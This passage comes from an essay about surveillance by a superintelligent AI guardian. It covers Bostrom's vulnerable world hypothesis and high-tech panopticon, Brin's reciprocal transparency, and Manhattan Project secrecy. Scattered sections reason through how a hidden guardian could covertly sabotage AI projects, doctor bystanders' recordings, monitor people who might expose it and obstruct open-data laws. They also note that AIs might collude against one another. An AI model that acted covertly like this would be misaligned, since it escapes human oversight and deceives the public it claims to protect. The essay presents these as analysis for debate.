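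Finally, the guardian might intervene so rarely that nobody sees a pattern, but it would then have to know exactly which few threats would otherwise become catastrophes. Suppose 100 ambitious AI projects are under way, each with an even chance of failing without sabotage. If the guardian sabotages only the 3 dangerous ones, the expected number of failures rises from 50 to 51.5, which nobody would notice. If it can only narrow the danger to 20 projects and sabotages them all, the expected number is 60, and chance alone would produce at least that many failures about 3% of the time. With 40 suspects, the expected number is 70, and chance alone would produce at least that many about once in 25,000 tries.

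To intervene rarely, a guardian therefore needs to know a great deal, and it has to watch more closely to learn whatever it can't infer from existing data. An acknowledged guardian could instead openly halt all 20 suspect projects while it checked them, which would mean more interference but perhaps less surveillance.

### Publishing limits

Defenders of openness can reply that an open guardian could publish limits on what it watches, and people could hold it to them. It might promise never to listen inside homes, or to delete most records after a month. A hidden guardian could follow the same rules, but nobody would know about them or could complain when it broke them. Published limits might also reduce evasion and resistance, because people would have less to fear.

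This reply assumes that somebody can check whether the guardian keeps its promises. The Wikimedia lawsuit shows how hard that can be even with a human agency that is publicly known to exist. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency*, the district court ruled for the government in December 2019 because Wikimedia had not presented enough evidence that the NSA was monitoring its communications. The court added that even with such evidence, it would have had to dismiss the case because of the government's privilege to protect state secrets. An acknowledged guardian with secret methods could be just as hard to challenge.

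Somebody also has to be able to make the guardian comply. A court can order an agency to stop, but it is unclear who could force a superintelligent AI to do anything. Goertzel proposes building the limits into its goals, including the inhibition against acts that most people would oppose. He admits that the nanny might misinterpret those goals, including the goal of listening to people who think it has misinterpreted them. According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. If they are right, building a guardian that could not break its limits would be about as hard as building one that didn't need them.

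Plotters can also use published limits to avoid being watched. If the guardian promises not to listen inside homes, they will meet at home. The guardian can safely make that promise only if they must eventually do something outside, such as buying a rare ingredient, that it is still allowed to see.

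## Bostrom's case that the danger sets the level of surveillance

The arguments for hiding and for openness are both about what a guardian would have to watch beyond what protection itself requires. Nick Bostrom's work is about how much surveillance protection requires. If he is right, some inventions would force any guardian to watch everybody, so a hidden one would watch no more people than an open one.

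### The urn and the four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody can put a ball back after drawing it.

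Bostrom's main example begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, a few cities would have burned, and governments might then have tried to confiscate the world's glass and batteries, using paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

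The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The arrangement that would have to change is what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features:

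- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

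Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sorts the possible black balls by what would go wrong.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker relatively unscathed | Global governance |
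| 2b | A great many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | Caution, though Bostrom thinks it offers limited protection |

Only type-1 vulnerabilities lead directly to watching everybody. To prevent a nuclear first strike, a global authority could order states to dismantle their weapons and then inspect weapons facilities for new ones. Closer surveillance of ordinary citizens might even make such wars worse, since Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on strong social control. Greenhouse gases take time to build up, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. A state might have to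 catch some other threats early, such as Bostrom's imagined mob that kills everyone who refuses to join it, but type-1 vulnerabilities always require stopping people beforehand.

### Why easy destruction leads to preventive policing

Whether a world has a type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Bostrom thinks that most cities might survive in a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, so that world might not have a type-1 vulnerability. It would have one if the same team could spend the year making a germ that kills billions from a single release.

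Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment can deter. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. Suppose all 8,000 try to use the new technology. If each can destroy a city, and civilisation could survive the loss of ten cities, a protector can miss about one attempt in 800. If one attempt can kill billions, the protector can miss no more than about one in 800,000 to keep the risk of any success to 1%. The protector also cannot leave many people unwatched. If it ignored a random 0.1% of humanity, about eight of the 8,000 would go unwatched.

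An acknowledged guardian's clearest advantage was deterrence, which fails against people who don't care about getting caught. Changing people's minds would not help much either, unless it worked on nearly all of them. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a future technology. The number could be one or several hundred, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the possibilities cover four orders of magnitude, for example, halving the residual rules out only log₁₀2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 per cent, of the range.

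The other remedies have gaps too. Censors cannot stop somebody else from making the same discovery, and restricting materials fails when the materials are as common as glass. The remaining option is to monitor people closely enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an attack. Bostrom adds that every state would have to take part, because a single state that refused could shelter the attackers.

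### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates this level of surveillance with the high-tech panopticon, which works as follows.

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most indoor spaces and vehicles.
2. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio.
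3. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing in real time, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
4. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that operates day and night.
5. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view.
6. The officer can also send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer ignores repeated warnings to stop, the police may make an arrest.

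The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until investigators need them. Both software and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of all the ways someone could use such a system.

Bostrom writes that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the cost fell to around $140 per person per year. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. World GDP that year was roughly $87 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the share about 1.2%. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries, world GDP was roughly $135 trillion and the share about 0.8%. Bostrom doesn't say which measure he used, but his claim holds only at purchasing-power parity. At market rates, the cost would have to fall below about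 $113 per person a year.

Neither measure is clearly the right one, since cameras and chips sell at world prices while officers earn local wages. Bostrom also gives $140 as a price at which the system would become affordable, and he doesn't estimate what it would cost. He thinks that at this price it would plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes and cutting much of the expense of police, courts and prisons.

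### Eight million false alarms

Suppose the software catches all 8,000 dangerous people but wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000, the same error rate as in the earlier example of a guardian that relied on existing records. Like that guardian, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, and only about one in 1,000 of the people it flagged would be dangerous.

The officers could probably cope with the false alarms. If each took ten minutes to review, 8 million would occupy about 167,000 officers for an eight-hour shift. The people under watch would find the false alarms harder to ignore. If the software's daily judgments were independent, it would wrongly flag about 2.4 billion people at least once a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as chemistry teachers and amateur rocket builders.

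In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymised feed to 100 randomly chosen jurors, and if at least 10 voted to investigate, the authorities would receive it with the identity restored. Reviewing 8 million alarms this way would take 800 million viewings. If each juror had an independent 5% chance of wrongly voting to investigate, the juries would send about 2.8% of the innocent people, or 225,000, to the authorities. With a 10% chance, they would send more than half. Jurors watching the same confusing video would also tend to make the same mistake. The juries would make it harder for one biased officer to pick on somebody, but 100 strangers would watch each innocent person who set off an alarm.

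Another note describes a smaller system, in which the authorities would tag only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up 100 innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that ratio would give a list of about 808,000 people, or roughly 0.01% of humanity. The software in the example flags 1,000 innocent people for every real plotter, so it would have to make only a tenth as many mistakes to produce such a list. If the list missed 1% of the plotters, 80 of them would go untagged. Somebody would also have to look at everybody else, at least briefly, to decide who belonged on it.

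These error rates are invented, and a superintelligent guardian might make far fewer errors than software backed by officers and jurors. It would still observe all 8 billion people, but it would rarely need to look more closely at an innocent one.

### A system on standby, and a reason without a verdict

Bostrom also considers building the system in advance without using it anywhere near fully. He worries that a black ball might come with little warning. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction. Governments could then have only days or hours to respond, but a worldwide surveillance system would take years to build.

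A completely idle system watches nobody until somebody switches it on to watch everyone. Bostrom accepts that keeping a system on standby risks what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing that risk through structured transparency, which would require several independent parties to agree before the system could operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis, though he doesn't show that this is likely.

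All of this is a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and Bostrom says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not say whether such measures would be desirable overall. He lists several downsides, including despots becoming harder to overthrow and people growing blandly conventional because everything they do is recorded, but he says almost nothing about how to weigh them.

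Press reports of a talk Bostrom gave in Vancouver in April 2019 left out most of these qualifications. Futurism wrote that he "suggests we lean into mass government surveillance". The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, reported that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance. Both went further than the paper, but the misreading is easy to understand. Bostrom and van der Merwe end *How vulnerable is the world?*, a later essay for a general audience, by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there might be the only way to stabilise civilisation.

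### Criticisms and replies

*On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how many people would be dangerous. Terrorists who want something might compromise, while cults that want to end the world for its own sake are rarer and probably less competent. The post also notes that very bad things still haven't happened, even though they seem fairly easy to cause. This is a good reason to doubt that today's technologies are type-1 vulnerabilities, but a weaker objection to a future technology that requires hardly any competence. Bostrom notes that both Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

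A smaller residual would not necessarily mean watching fewer people, either. If only one person in 100 million were dangerous, there would be 80 of them in the world, and nobody would know who they were, so the software would still have to watch everyone. At the same error rate, it would flag 100,000 innocent people for each dangerous one, which would make the surveillance much harder to justify.

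Perhaps no black ball exists. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen doesn't claim to know which hypothesis is true. He calls the panopticon an extreme solution, best considered only if Bostrom's hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is about to arrive. He adds that danger depends on the state of the world as well as on the laws of physics. Whether a new molecule starts a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond, so a guardian that gave everyone better vaccines might need to watch fewer biologists.

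Surveillance could also create more dangerous people. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković names this possibility after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Gradually expanding surveillance could then produce more people who want to destroy civilisation, which would seem to require more surveillance.

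A novel is not evidence of how large this effect would be. Bostrom's reasoning about orders of magnitude also suggests that doubling the residual should increase the risk only slightly, if halving it reduces the risk only slightly. The effect would matter more if surveillance multiplied the residual by ten or a hundred. It would also occur mainly under an acknowledged guardian, since people cannot resent surveillance they don't know about, though they might resent what a hidden guardian does to them without knowing who is responsible.

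Ćirković doesn't accuse Bostrom of recommending totalitarianism. He thinks Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, misunderstand this point, because the measures Bostrom suggests become harsher only as the threat grows. That defence assumes somebody can judge the threat correctly. *Democratising Risk*, a chapter on the study of existential risk, warns of "response risk", the danger that researchers in the field will recommend responses that do humanity more harm than good.

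*On the vulnerable world hypothesis* also objects to relying on one system, and prefers several overlapping defences, so that a catastrophe has to get past all of them. It expects that people who trusted a surveillance system would stop preparing for its failure. Bostrom recommends several other defences too, but a guardian that succeeded for decades could easily make them look like a waste of money, especially if it was hidden and nobody knew that their safety depended on it.

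### Broad and narrow dangers

Ćirković also proposes mapping the possible technologies in advance instead of treating each one as a surprise from the urn. A good car mechanic, he says, doesn't need to monitor every part, because she knows which parts tend to fail. He admits that this could count as part of the risk assessment Bostrom already recommends. Nobody has such a map, but a superintelligent guardian might be able to draw one, and it could then watch only the people who were close to a dangerous invention.

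Bostrom's own measures for narrower dangers work in a similar way. Governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain biology laboratories, monitor them at work, and track important materials and equipment. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, instead of anyone being able to buy a machine for making it. He warns that these measures would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

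How much difference hiding makes also depends on how broad the danger is. Suppose there are 5 million potential discoverers (an invented figure), spread evenly through the population and as likely as anyone else to be under protective surveillance already.

| People watched to prevent harm | Extra people watched to keep the secret | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 5 million | About 5,000% |
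| 80 million | 4.95 million | About 6% |
| 4 billion | 2.5 million | About 0.06% |
| 8 billion | 0 | None |

In practice, the people who could cause a catastrophe and the people who could discover a guardian probably overlap more than this, so the extra numbers would be smaller for a narrow danger. The same arithmetic applies to people who would resist an acknowledged guardian.

Even when everyone is already being watched, keeping the guardian hidden can make the surveillance deeper. Someone building a weapon has to handle materials at some point, so a camera and software that recognises objects might be enough to catch them. Someone who suspects that a guardian exists may only mention it to a friend. The panopticon's microphones would pick up the conversation, but the software would have to interpret it and look for suspicions about the guardian as well as signs of an attack. If this second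 search also wrongly flagged one person in 1,000, and its mistakes were independent of the first search's, the number of innocent people flagged would rise from 8 million to almost 16 million. A hidden guardian might also keep recordings of harmless conversations for decades in case they later turned out to be clues.

An acknowledged guardian could hand out tags, cameras worn around the neck, that would make evasion harder. A careful plotter can avoid the phone and pay through intermediaries, but the camera would still show everything he does, and taking it off would draw attention at once. A hidden guardian could not hand out tags and would have to get the same coverage some other way.

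The breadth of a danger can also change over time. Bostrom suggests that a black-ball technology might at first need specialised equipment and expertise, then become easy enough for an average person within several years. In the early years, an acknowledged guardian that met little resistance might need to watch only the staff of a few laboratories, while a hidden one would have to watch millions of potential discoverers as well. As the technology spread, the acknowledged guardian would have to watch more people, until both guardians were watching the same 8 billion.

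## Brin and Mann on letting the watched look back

Even when a danger leads to everyone being watched, people may be able to see a lot or a little of whoever is watching them. David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, thinks that how much they can see matters more than how much the watcher sees. He argued for letting people see their watchers, which he calls reciprocal transparency, in a 1996 magazine article and then in *The Transparent Society* (1998), a book about cameras and databases.

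### Two cities full of cameras

Brin begins the book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, with two imaginary cities. Both have tiny cameras on every lamp post, and street crime has nearly vanished from both. In the first city, the cameras send their pictures only to the police. In the second, anyone can use a wristwatch television to see the picture from any camera. A woman walking at night checks the next corner before she turns it, and an officer arresting a shoplifter is careful because strangers may be watching. The public can also look into police headquarters, including the room where officers control the cameras.

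His argument for the second city runs roughly as follows.

1. Cameras keep getting smaller and cheaper, so nobody can stop them from spreading.
2. A ban would bind ordinary people, while the police, the rich and the technically skilled went on using cameras in secret.
3. The real choice is therefore between cameras that only the powerful can use and cameras that everyone can use.
4. The powerful make terrible mistakes unless other people can find them out and hold them to account.
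5. The public should therefore have access to the cameras, and the power to act on what it sees.

The second step is the weakest, because a law can reduce surveillance without abolishing it. Brin borrows a line from the novelist Robert Heinlein, that privacy laws only "make the bugs smaller". But a police force that has to hide its cameras, for example, will find it hard to use the footage in court and may install fewer of them.

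Brin keeps homes off limits in the second city, and he thinks openness can protect privacy even in public places. Diners in a restaurant rarely stare at each other, partly because they would be caught. If the restaurant put up paper screens, a peeper could poke a hole in one and stare for as long as he liked. The comparison works for cameras only if people can find out who is looking at them. Brin leaves open whether people in the second city could, but people watched by a hidden guardian could not.

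### Mann's sousveillance

Steve Mann, a Canadian engineer known for wearing cameras he built himself, coined the word "sousveillance" for watching from below. It replaces the French *sur* (over) in "surveillance" with *sous* (under). Residents of Brin's second city look through a shared network that somebody has to run, while Mann wants people to carry their own cameras and keep their own recordings. Those recordings are harder for a powerful watcher to falsify, because it would have to tamper with them one by one, whereas it could doctor a shared feed in one place. Mann's approach also brings cameras into every place their wearers go, including other people's homes.

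In an email to a mailing list, Brin (2005) called Mann's movement the radical version of reciprocal transparency. He wrote that it went beyond what he had in mind and that it "creeps me out", though he preferred it to a world where everyone was blind. He has since adopted the word "sousveillance", and on his transparency page he calls it "the wellspring of freedom".

### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

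The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008, in *Privacy and Power*, that mutual disclosure fails when one side already has more power. A police officer who sees a driver's identification can search databases for her name, open a record on her or put her on a watch list. She gains nothing comparable by seeing the officer's identification. Schneier compares existing power to the exponent in an equation for the value of new information.

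He doesn't write the equation out, but the simplest version would be

value = (information)^(power)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver's power is 1 and the officer's is 2. If each learns 10 units of information about the other, that information is worth 10 to her and 100 to him. If each learns 20 units, it is worth 20 to her and 400 to him. Both exchange equal amounts each time, but the gap in value grows from 90 to 380. Schneier concludes that forcing openness on governments is generally good and forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad.

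He also describes a case in which watching from below worked. New York police arrested 17-year-old Erik Crespo over a shooting in 2005, and he secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that he had questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15, and the detective was indicted for perjury.

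Brin replied in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that modern societies have restrained the powerful by setting them against one another, such as regulators against tycoons and unions against management. Citizens who join a campaigning organisation pool their power, or in Schneier's terms raise their shared exponent. Brin also expects that the powerful would decide which people were powerful enough for the public to watch, and would exploit every exception.

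Schneier and Brin agree on more than their tone suggests, since both want the public to be able to film the police. Schneier is right that equal disclosure does not make unequal people equal. Brin hardly disputes this, because his remedy is to find strong allies for the weaker side. Crespo's case is a good example, since the recording gave him no power over the detective until a defence lawyer could use it and a prosecutor was willing to act on it.

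Brin's case for making ordinary people open to the government is weaker. Courts and journalists can examine the police without the police being able to examine everyone. He answers that elites have never let anyone stop them from watching, which may be true, but that is a reason to expect surveillance, not to welcome it. One of Schneier's readers, posting as Karellen, suggested letting the public read a log of every database search an officer makes. Another reader replied that the officer could keep a secret list on paper, and that a government honest enough to log everything could also be trusted to respect privacy.

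### When the watcher is a superintelligence

The public could hold an acknowledged guardian to account only if people could understand what they saw of it and act on it, and both are doubtful. AI companies already limit outsiders' access. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that outside evaluators almost never receive the weights of a proprietary model, the numbers that make it work. Even full access might not be enough. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes an AI system that proved a mathematical conjecture on the third day of a run. The proof-checking program Lean accepted every step, but people still had to make sense of the result. A guardian's judgement that a certain chemist is planning an attack would be harder to check, because no program could confirm it step by step.

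People may not need to understand everything themselves. IEET's *The Real Reason to Ensure AI Rights* points out that most citizens already don't understand difficult questions of science or finance, and are reassured when they see experts hold each other to account. But this reassurance is justified only if the experts are rivals, and a single guardian has no rivals.

Punishment is the harder problem. A city can suspend one police officer because it has others. If a guardian is the only thing preventing engineered plagues, switching it off for a month to investigate it would leave nothing to stop the plague-makers during that time. Even with complete proof that the guardian had abused its power, the public could have good reason to leave it running.

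### Brin's rival AIs

Brin accepts that people will not be able to keep up with advanced AI. In his 2023 WIRED essay, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he proposes that AIs police one another. Each would be a separate individual with a registered name, and the most capable would each keep a "soul kernel" in a specific piece of hardware, so that others could check who they were dealing with. The AIs would be roughly equal in strength and would compete for rewards, such as more memory or processing power, by reporting each other's misconduct. People, companies and other AIs could refuse to do business with any AI that failed to identify itself.

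In a short essay on resilience, Brin (2026) again recommends reciprocal competition as the only method that has ever tamed human predators. In an interview summarised in Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he also proposes a unique digital licence for every AI agent and "white hat" AIs to fight the bad ones. Identifying agents may be difficult, because software can copy itself and split up. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law cannot hold AIs accountable without first working out which of them did what.

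The AIs might also prefer to cooperate with each other. Brin writes on the web page for his 2026 book *AiLIEN MINDS* that AIs given agency "collude and manipulate for advantage". The rewards for informing would have to exceed what the AIs could gain by keeping quiet together. Brin admits in the WIRED essay that he doesn't know whether the proposal will work, but he thinks nothing else can.

Brin's approach depends on rivalry, so it would not work with a single dominant guardian. In a 2023 blog post, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, he writes that rivalry is impossible if one corporation, government or "skynet" (the all-controlling AI of the *Terminator* films) is in charge. Tegmark's gatekeeper is a milder case of the same problem, because it exists only to prevent a second superintelligence, which is what Brin would use to keep the gatekeeper honest.

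A group of guardians of similar strength could check each other, and people could suspend one without losing all their protection. But this might increase the surveillance of people. Suppose one guardian has a woman arrested because of something it heard in her kitchen. The others can't tell whether the arrest was justified unless they hear the recording too. If they review only arrests, few people lose any more privacy. But to find anyone the first guardian wrongly ignored, they also need recordings of the people it left alone, and each guardian may end up listening to everyone.

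### A hidden guardian in a transparent society

Brin imagines that officials in his first city might claim to have removed the cameras when they had only made them smaller, leaving residents to believe they had privacy. Those residents at least know that they have a police force and can ask it questions. People living under a hidden guardian don't know there is anyone to look back at. As a fallback, Brin argues elsewhere in his essays on transparency that everybody can observe what elites do, even if nobody can be sure what they know. This fails too if the guardian's actions look like illness, faulty equipment or luck.

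The public might still find the guardian by accident. In an earlier example, a guardian with 10,000 potential discoverers faced 0.1 exposures a year and had to intercept 90% of them. Suppose that electricity companies, chip makers and satellite operators publish their data, and 100 million people look through it. Even if each is 100 times less likely to expose the guardian than one of the original 10,000, together they add 10 exposures a year. The guardian then has to intercept 99.9% of exposures, and the number of people it must watch to protect its secret rises from 10,000 to about 100 million.

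Private cameras cause a similar problem. If 20 bystanders film an intervention, and the guardian has a 99% chance of successfully altering each recording, it has only about an 82% chance of altering them all. With 100 bystanders, the chance falls to about 37%. These figures assume that each attempt is independent. A guardian that found a flaw shared by every camera's software might do much better.

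Brin's rival AIs would be few, but they might pose the greatest risk of exposing a hidden guardian. They would earn rewards for reporting an unregistered superintelligence, and they could recognise traces that no person would. Brin also thinks that some AI research goes on in secret. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from his new book published in Metro Silicon Valley, he argues that a forced pause in AI research would drive talented people into secret laboratories. A hidden guardian could come from such a laboratory, and other AIs might look for one there.

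Transparency would help a hidden guardian in some ways. It could watch through public cameras without installing its own, and its requests would be lost among those of millions of other viewers. Brin's book discusses how image processing could end the use of photographs as proof, and a public used to fakes might dismiss a genuine video of the guardian at work. The guardian would probably still prefer a society that kept its data closed, and it might quietly obstruct open-data laws to get one.

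### Brin's city and Bostrom's panopticon

An acknowledged guardian could let people see what it was watching. Brin's second city does this, in effect taking down the blinds on Bentham's lodge. But plotters could look too and, as with published limits, learn where the guardian wasn't looking. To have no such gaps to reveal, the guardian would have to watch everything equally.

Mutual visibility also involves a great deal of surveillance. Suppose a million people live in Brin's second city and each spends 10 minutes a day looking at the others through the cameras. The average resident is then watched by other residents for 10 minutes a day. In the earlier panopticon example, the officers' 8 million ten-minute reviews a day average only 0.6 seconds for each of 8 billion people.

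| | Brin's second city | Bostrom's high-tech panopticon |
|---|---|---|
| Who can watch | Any resident | Software, then officers if something looks suspicious |
| Where | Mostly outdoors; homes are exempt | Almost everywhere, including homes |
| Human viewing per person per day (invented figures) | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| Automatic monitoring | Optional search programs | Continuous |

People therefore do far more watching in Brin's city, while the panopticon records much more of each life. Which is worse depends partly on whom someone has to fear. A political dissident might prefer the city, where she can at least see what the police are doing. A woman hiding from a violent ex-husband might prefer the panopticon, because in the city he can follow her from camera to camera. Brin recognises this danger and asks whether the city should bar convicted felons from the network.

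If an acknowledged guardian were added to the city, it would watch people to prevent harm, and people would go on watching each other as before. Schneier's one-way openness would involve less surveillance overall, since the public would see the guardian's conduct but not their neighbours' lives. But much of that conduct consists of handling information about those neighbours, so inspectors would need some way, perhaps cryptographic, to check it without seeing everything the guardian saw.

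### "Small kills all"

Brin has also discussed the kind of danger that leads Bostrom to consider a panopticon. Foresight Institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, James Risberg's summary of one of Brin's talks, calls it "small kills all", meaning technology that lets fairly small groups do massive damage. Brin says he has often raised it with security agencies. According to the summary, Chinese intellectuals use this danger to defend a pyramid-shaped society, arguing that only central control can catch the rare attack that would kill everyone.

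Brin replies that pyramid societies are stable but "stupid", meaning authoritarian and abusive as well as bad at governing. He claims that 90% of a modern society's ways of detecting errors are "flat and reciprocal", with people catching each other's mistakes instead of waiting for orders from above. He accepts that a society without oligarchs could still go wrong if 51% of its people voted to suppress the other 49%. His answer is a culture that hates nosiness more than nonconformity, where people who pry into their neighbours' lives look like bullies.

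Many observers can make a plot very likely to be reported. Suppose that each person who comes across it has an independent 5% chance of recognising and reporting it. With about 130 such people, the plot has less than a 1 in 800 chance of going unreported, and with about 265, less than 1 in 800,000. Bostrom's example of 8,000 would-be attackers required the first rate if each could destroy a city and the second if each could kill billions. But nobody may see a person working alone at home, and a culture in which people despise nosiness would discourage neighbours from asking about a strange smell.

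Flat systems also tend to learn from mistakes after they happen. Brin argues that ordinary citizens with information were the most effective defenders on 11 September 2001. Passengers on the fourth hijacked plane heard by phone about the earlier attacks and fought the hijackers, but by then the other three planes had hit their targets. A society can recover from an attack on that scale and learn from it, but it might not survive the first release of a germ that kills billions.

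In his book, published three years before September 2001, Brin asked readers to imagine terrorists toppling both towers of the World Trade Center, or devastating a city with a nuclear weapon or a plague. He warned that the FBI would respond by asking for new powers to watch people. Reciprocal transparency would let the public watch how the FBI used those powers, but it would not show that they were unnecessary. Brin's city would probably need cameras in homes to catch a lone plague-maker before the first release, and if it kept its rule of open access, neighbours could watch those feeds too.

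## Keeping the atomic bomb secret, and what silence gave away

Every estimate so far of how many outsiders a hidden guardian would have to watch has used invented numbers. There are some real ones from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" when he approved the work in March 1942. According to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, officials came to take this as an order to hide even the project's existence. That makes the project a closer match for a hidden guardian than an intelligence service is.

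The Manhattan Project's managers very tightly controlled the people inside it. It is less clear whether that alone could have protected the secret, or whether they also had to watch outsiders who might work it out.

### Unpublished papers, compartments and remote sites

The secrecy began with the physicists. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938, and in 1939 refugee physicists in the United States began asking their colleagues to stop publishing on it. Many refused at first. According to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), self-censorship took more than a year to become fairly complete. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a later government history, credits a committee of the National Research Council, which from April 1940 persuaded most American scientists to hold back papers on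 fission. Authors could still submit their work to journals. Two letters reporting the discovery of plutonium reached the *Physical Review* early in 1941, but its editors did not print them until April 1946, as APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) recounts.

After the army took over the bomb project in 1942, it relied on compartmentalization, giving employees only the information they needed for their jobs. They worked in small teams that could not discuss or inspect each other's work. The army treated suppliers the same way. It distributed the plants' blueprints in pieces and forbade companies to make and assemble a piece of equipment in one place. It also told plant managers to split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that nobody could easily tell what the materials were for.

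Compartments reduce the need for surveillance, because people who see only one piece have less to give away, but they also slow the work down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the United States could have had the bomb 18 months earlier, but that nobody put two and two together because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Szilard had opposed the policy throughout, so his figure may be too high. Another physicist, Edward Condon, decided after a month at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, that he would be more useful to the war effort elsewhere.

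The army put its main sites in remote parts of the country, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. About 1,200 residents had to leave their homes at Hanford. The remote locations kept strangers away, but a new town of several thousand people in the New Mexico hills was conspicuous. Colonel Whitney Ashbridge, the military head of Los Alamos, wrote in 1944 that thousands of local construction workers had been inside. He had heard that everyone in nearby Santa Fe knew about some sort of scientific project but lost interest after several months without learning more.

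None of these methods involves watching outsiders. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, suspected as early as February 1942 that they might not be enough. The navy had refused a security clearance to Arthur Compton, a leading fission scientist, because he had signed political petitions. Bush overruled it. He argued that the press had already speculated so much about uranium that a scientist who might be a security risk was safer inside the project, sworn to secrecy and under observation. He thought that if the work came close to succeeding, it would be well to "put under thorough control practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject, but he added that the time for this had not arrived.

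Bush's idea was to turn potential discoverers into insiders. A hidden guardian could not swear anyone to secrecy without revealing itself, but it could perhaps set up a company that hired potential discoverers and kept them busy with something else.

### A list of words not to print

On 28 June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the US Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. The New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond “Deadline”* (2017) reproduces what it asked them not to mention:

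- the production or use of "atom smashing", atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting or anything equivalent
- the military use of radium or radioactive materials, heavy water, high-voltage discharge equipment or cyclotrons (machines that accelerate particles)
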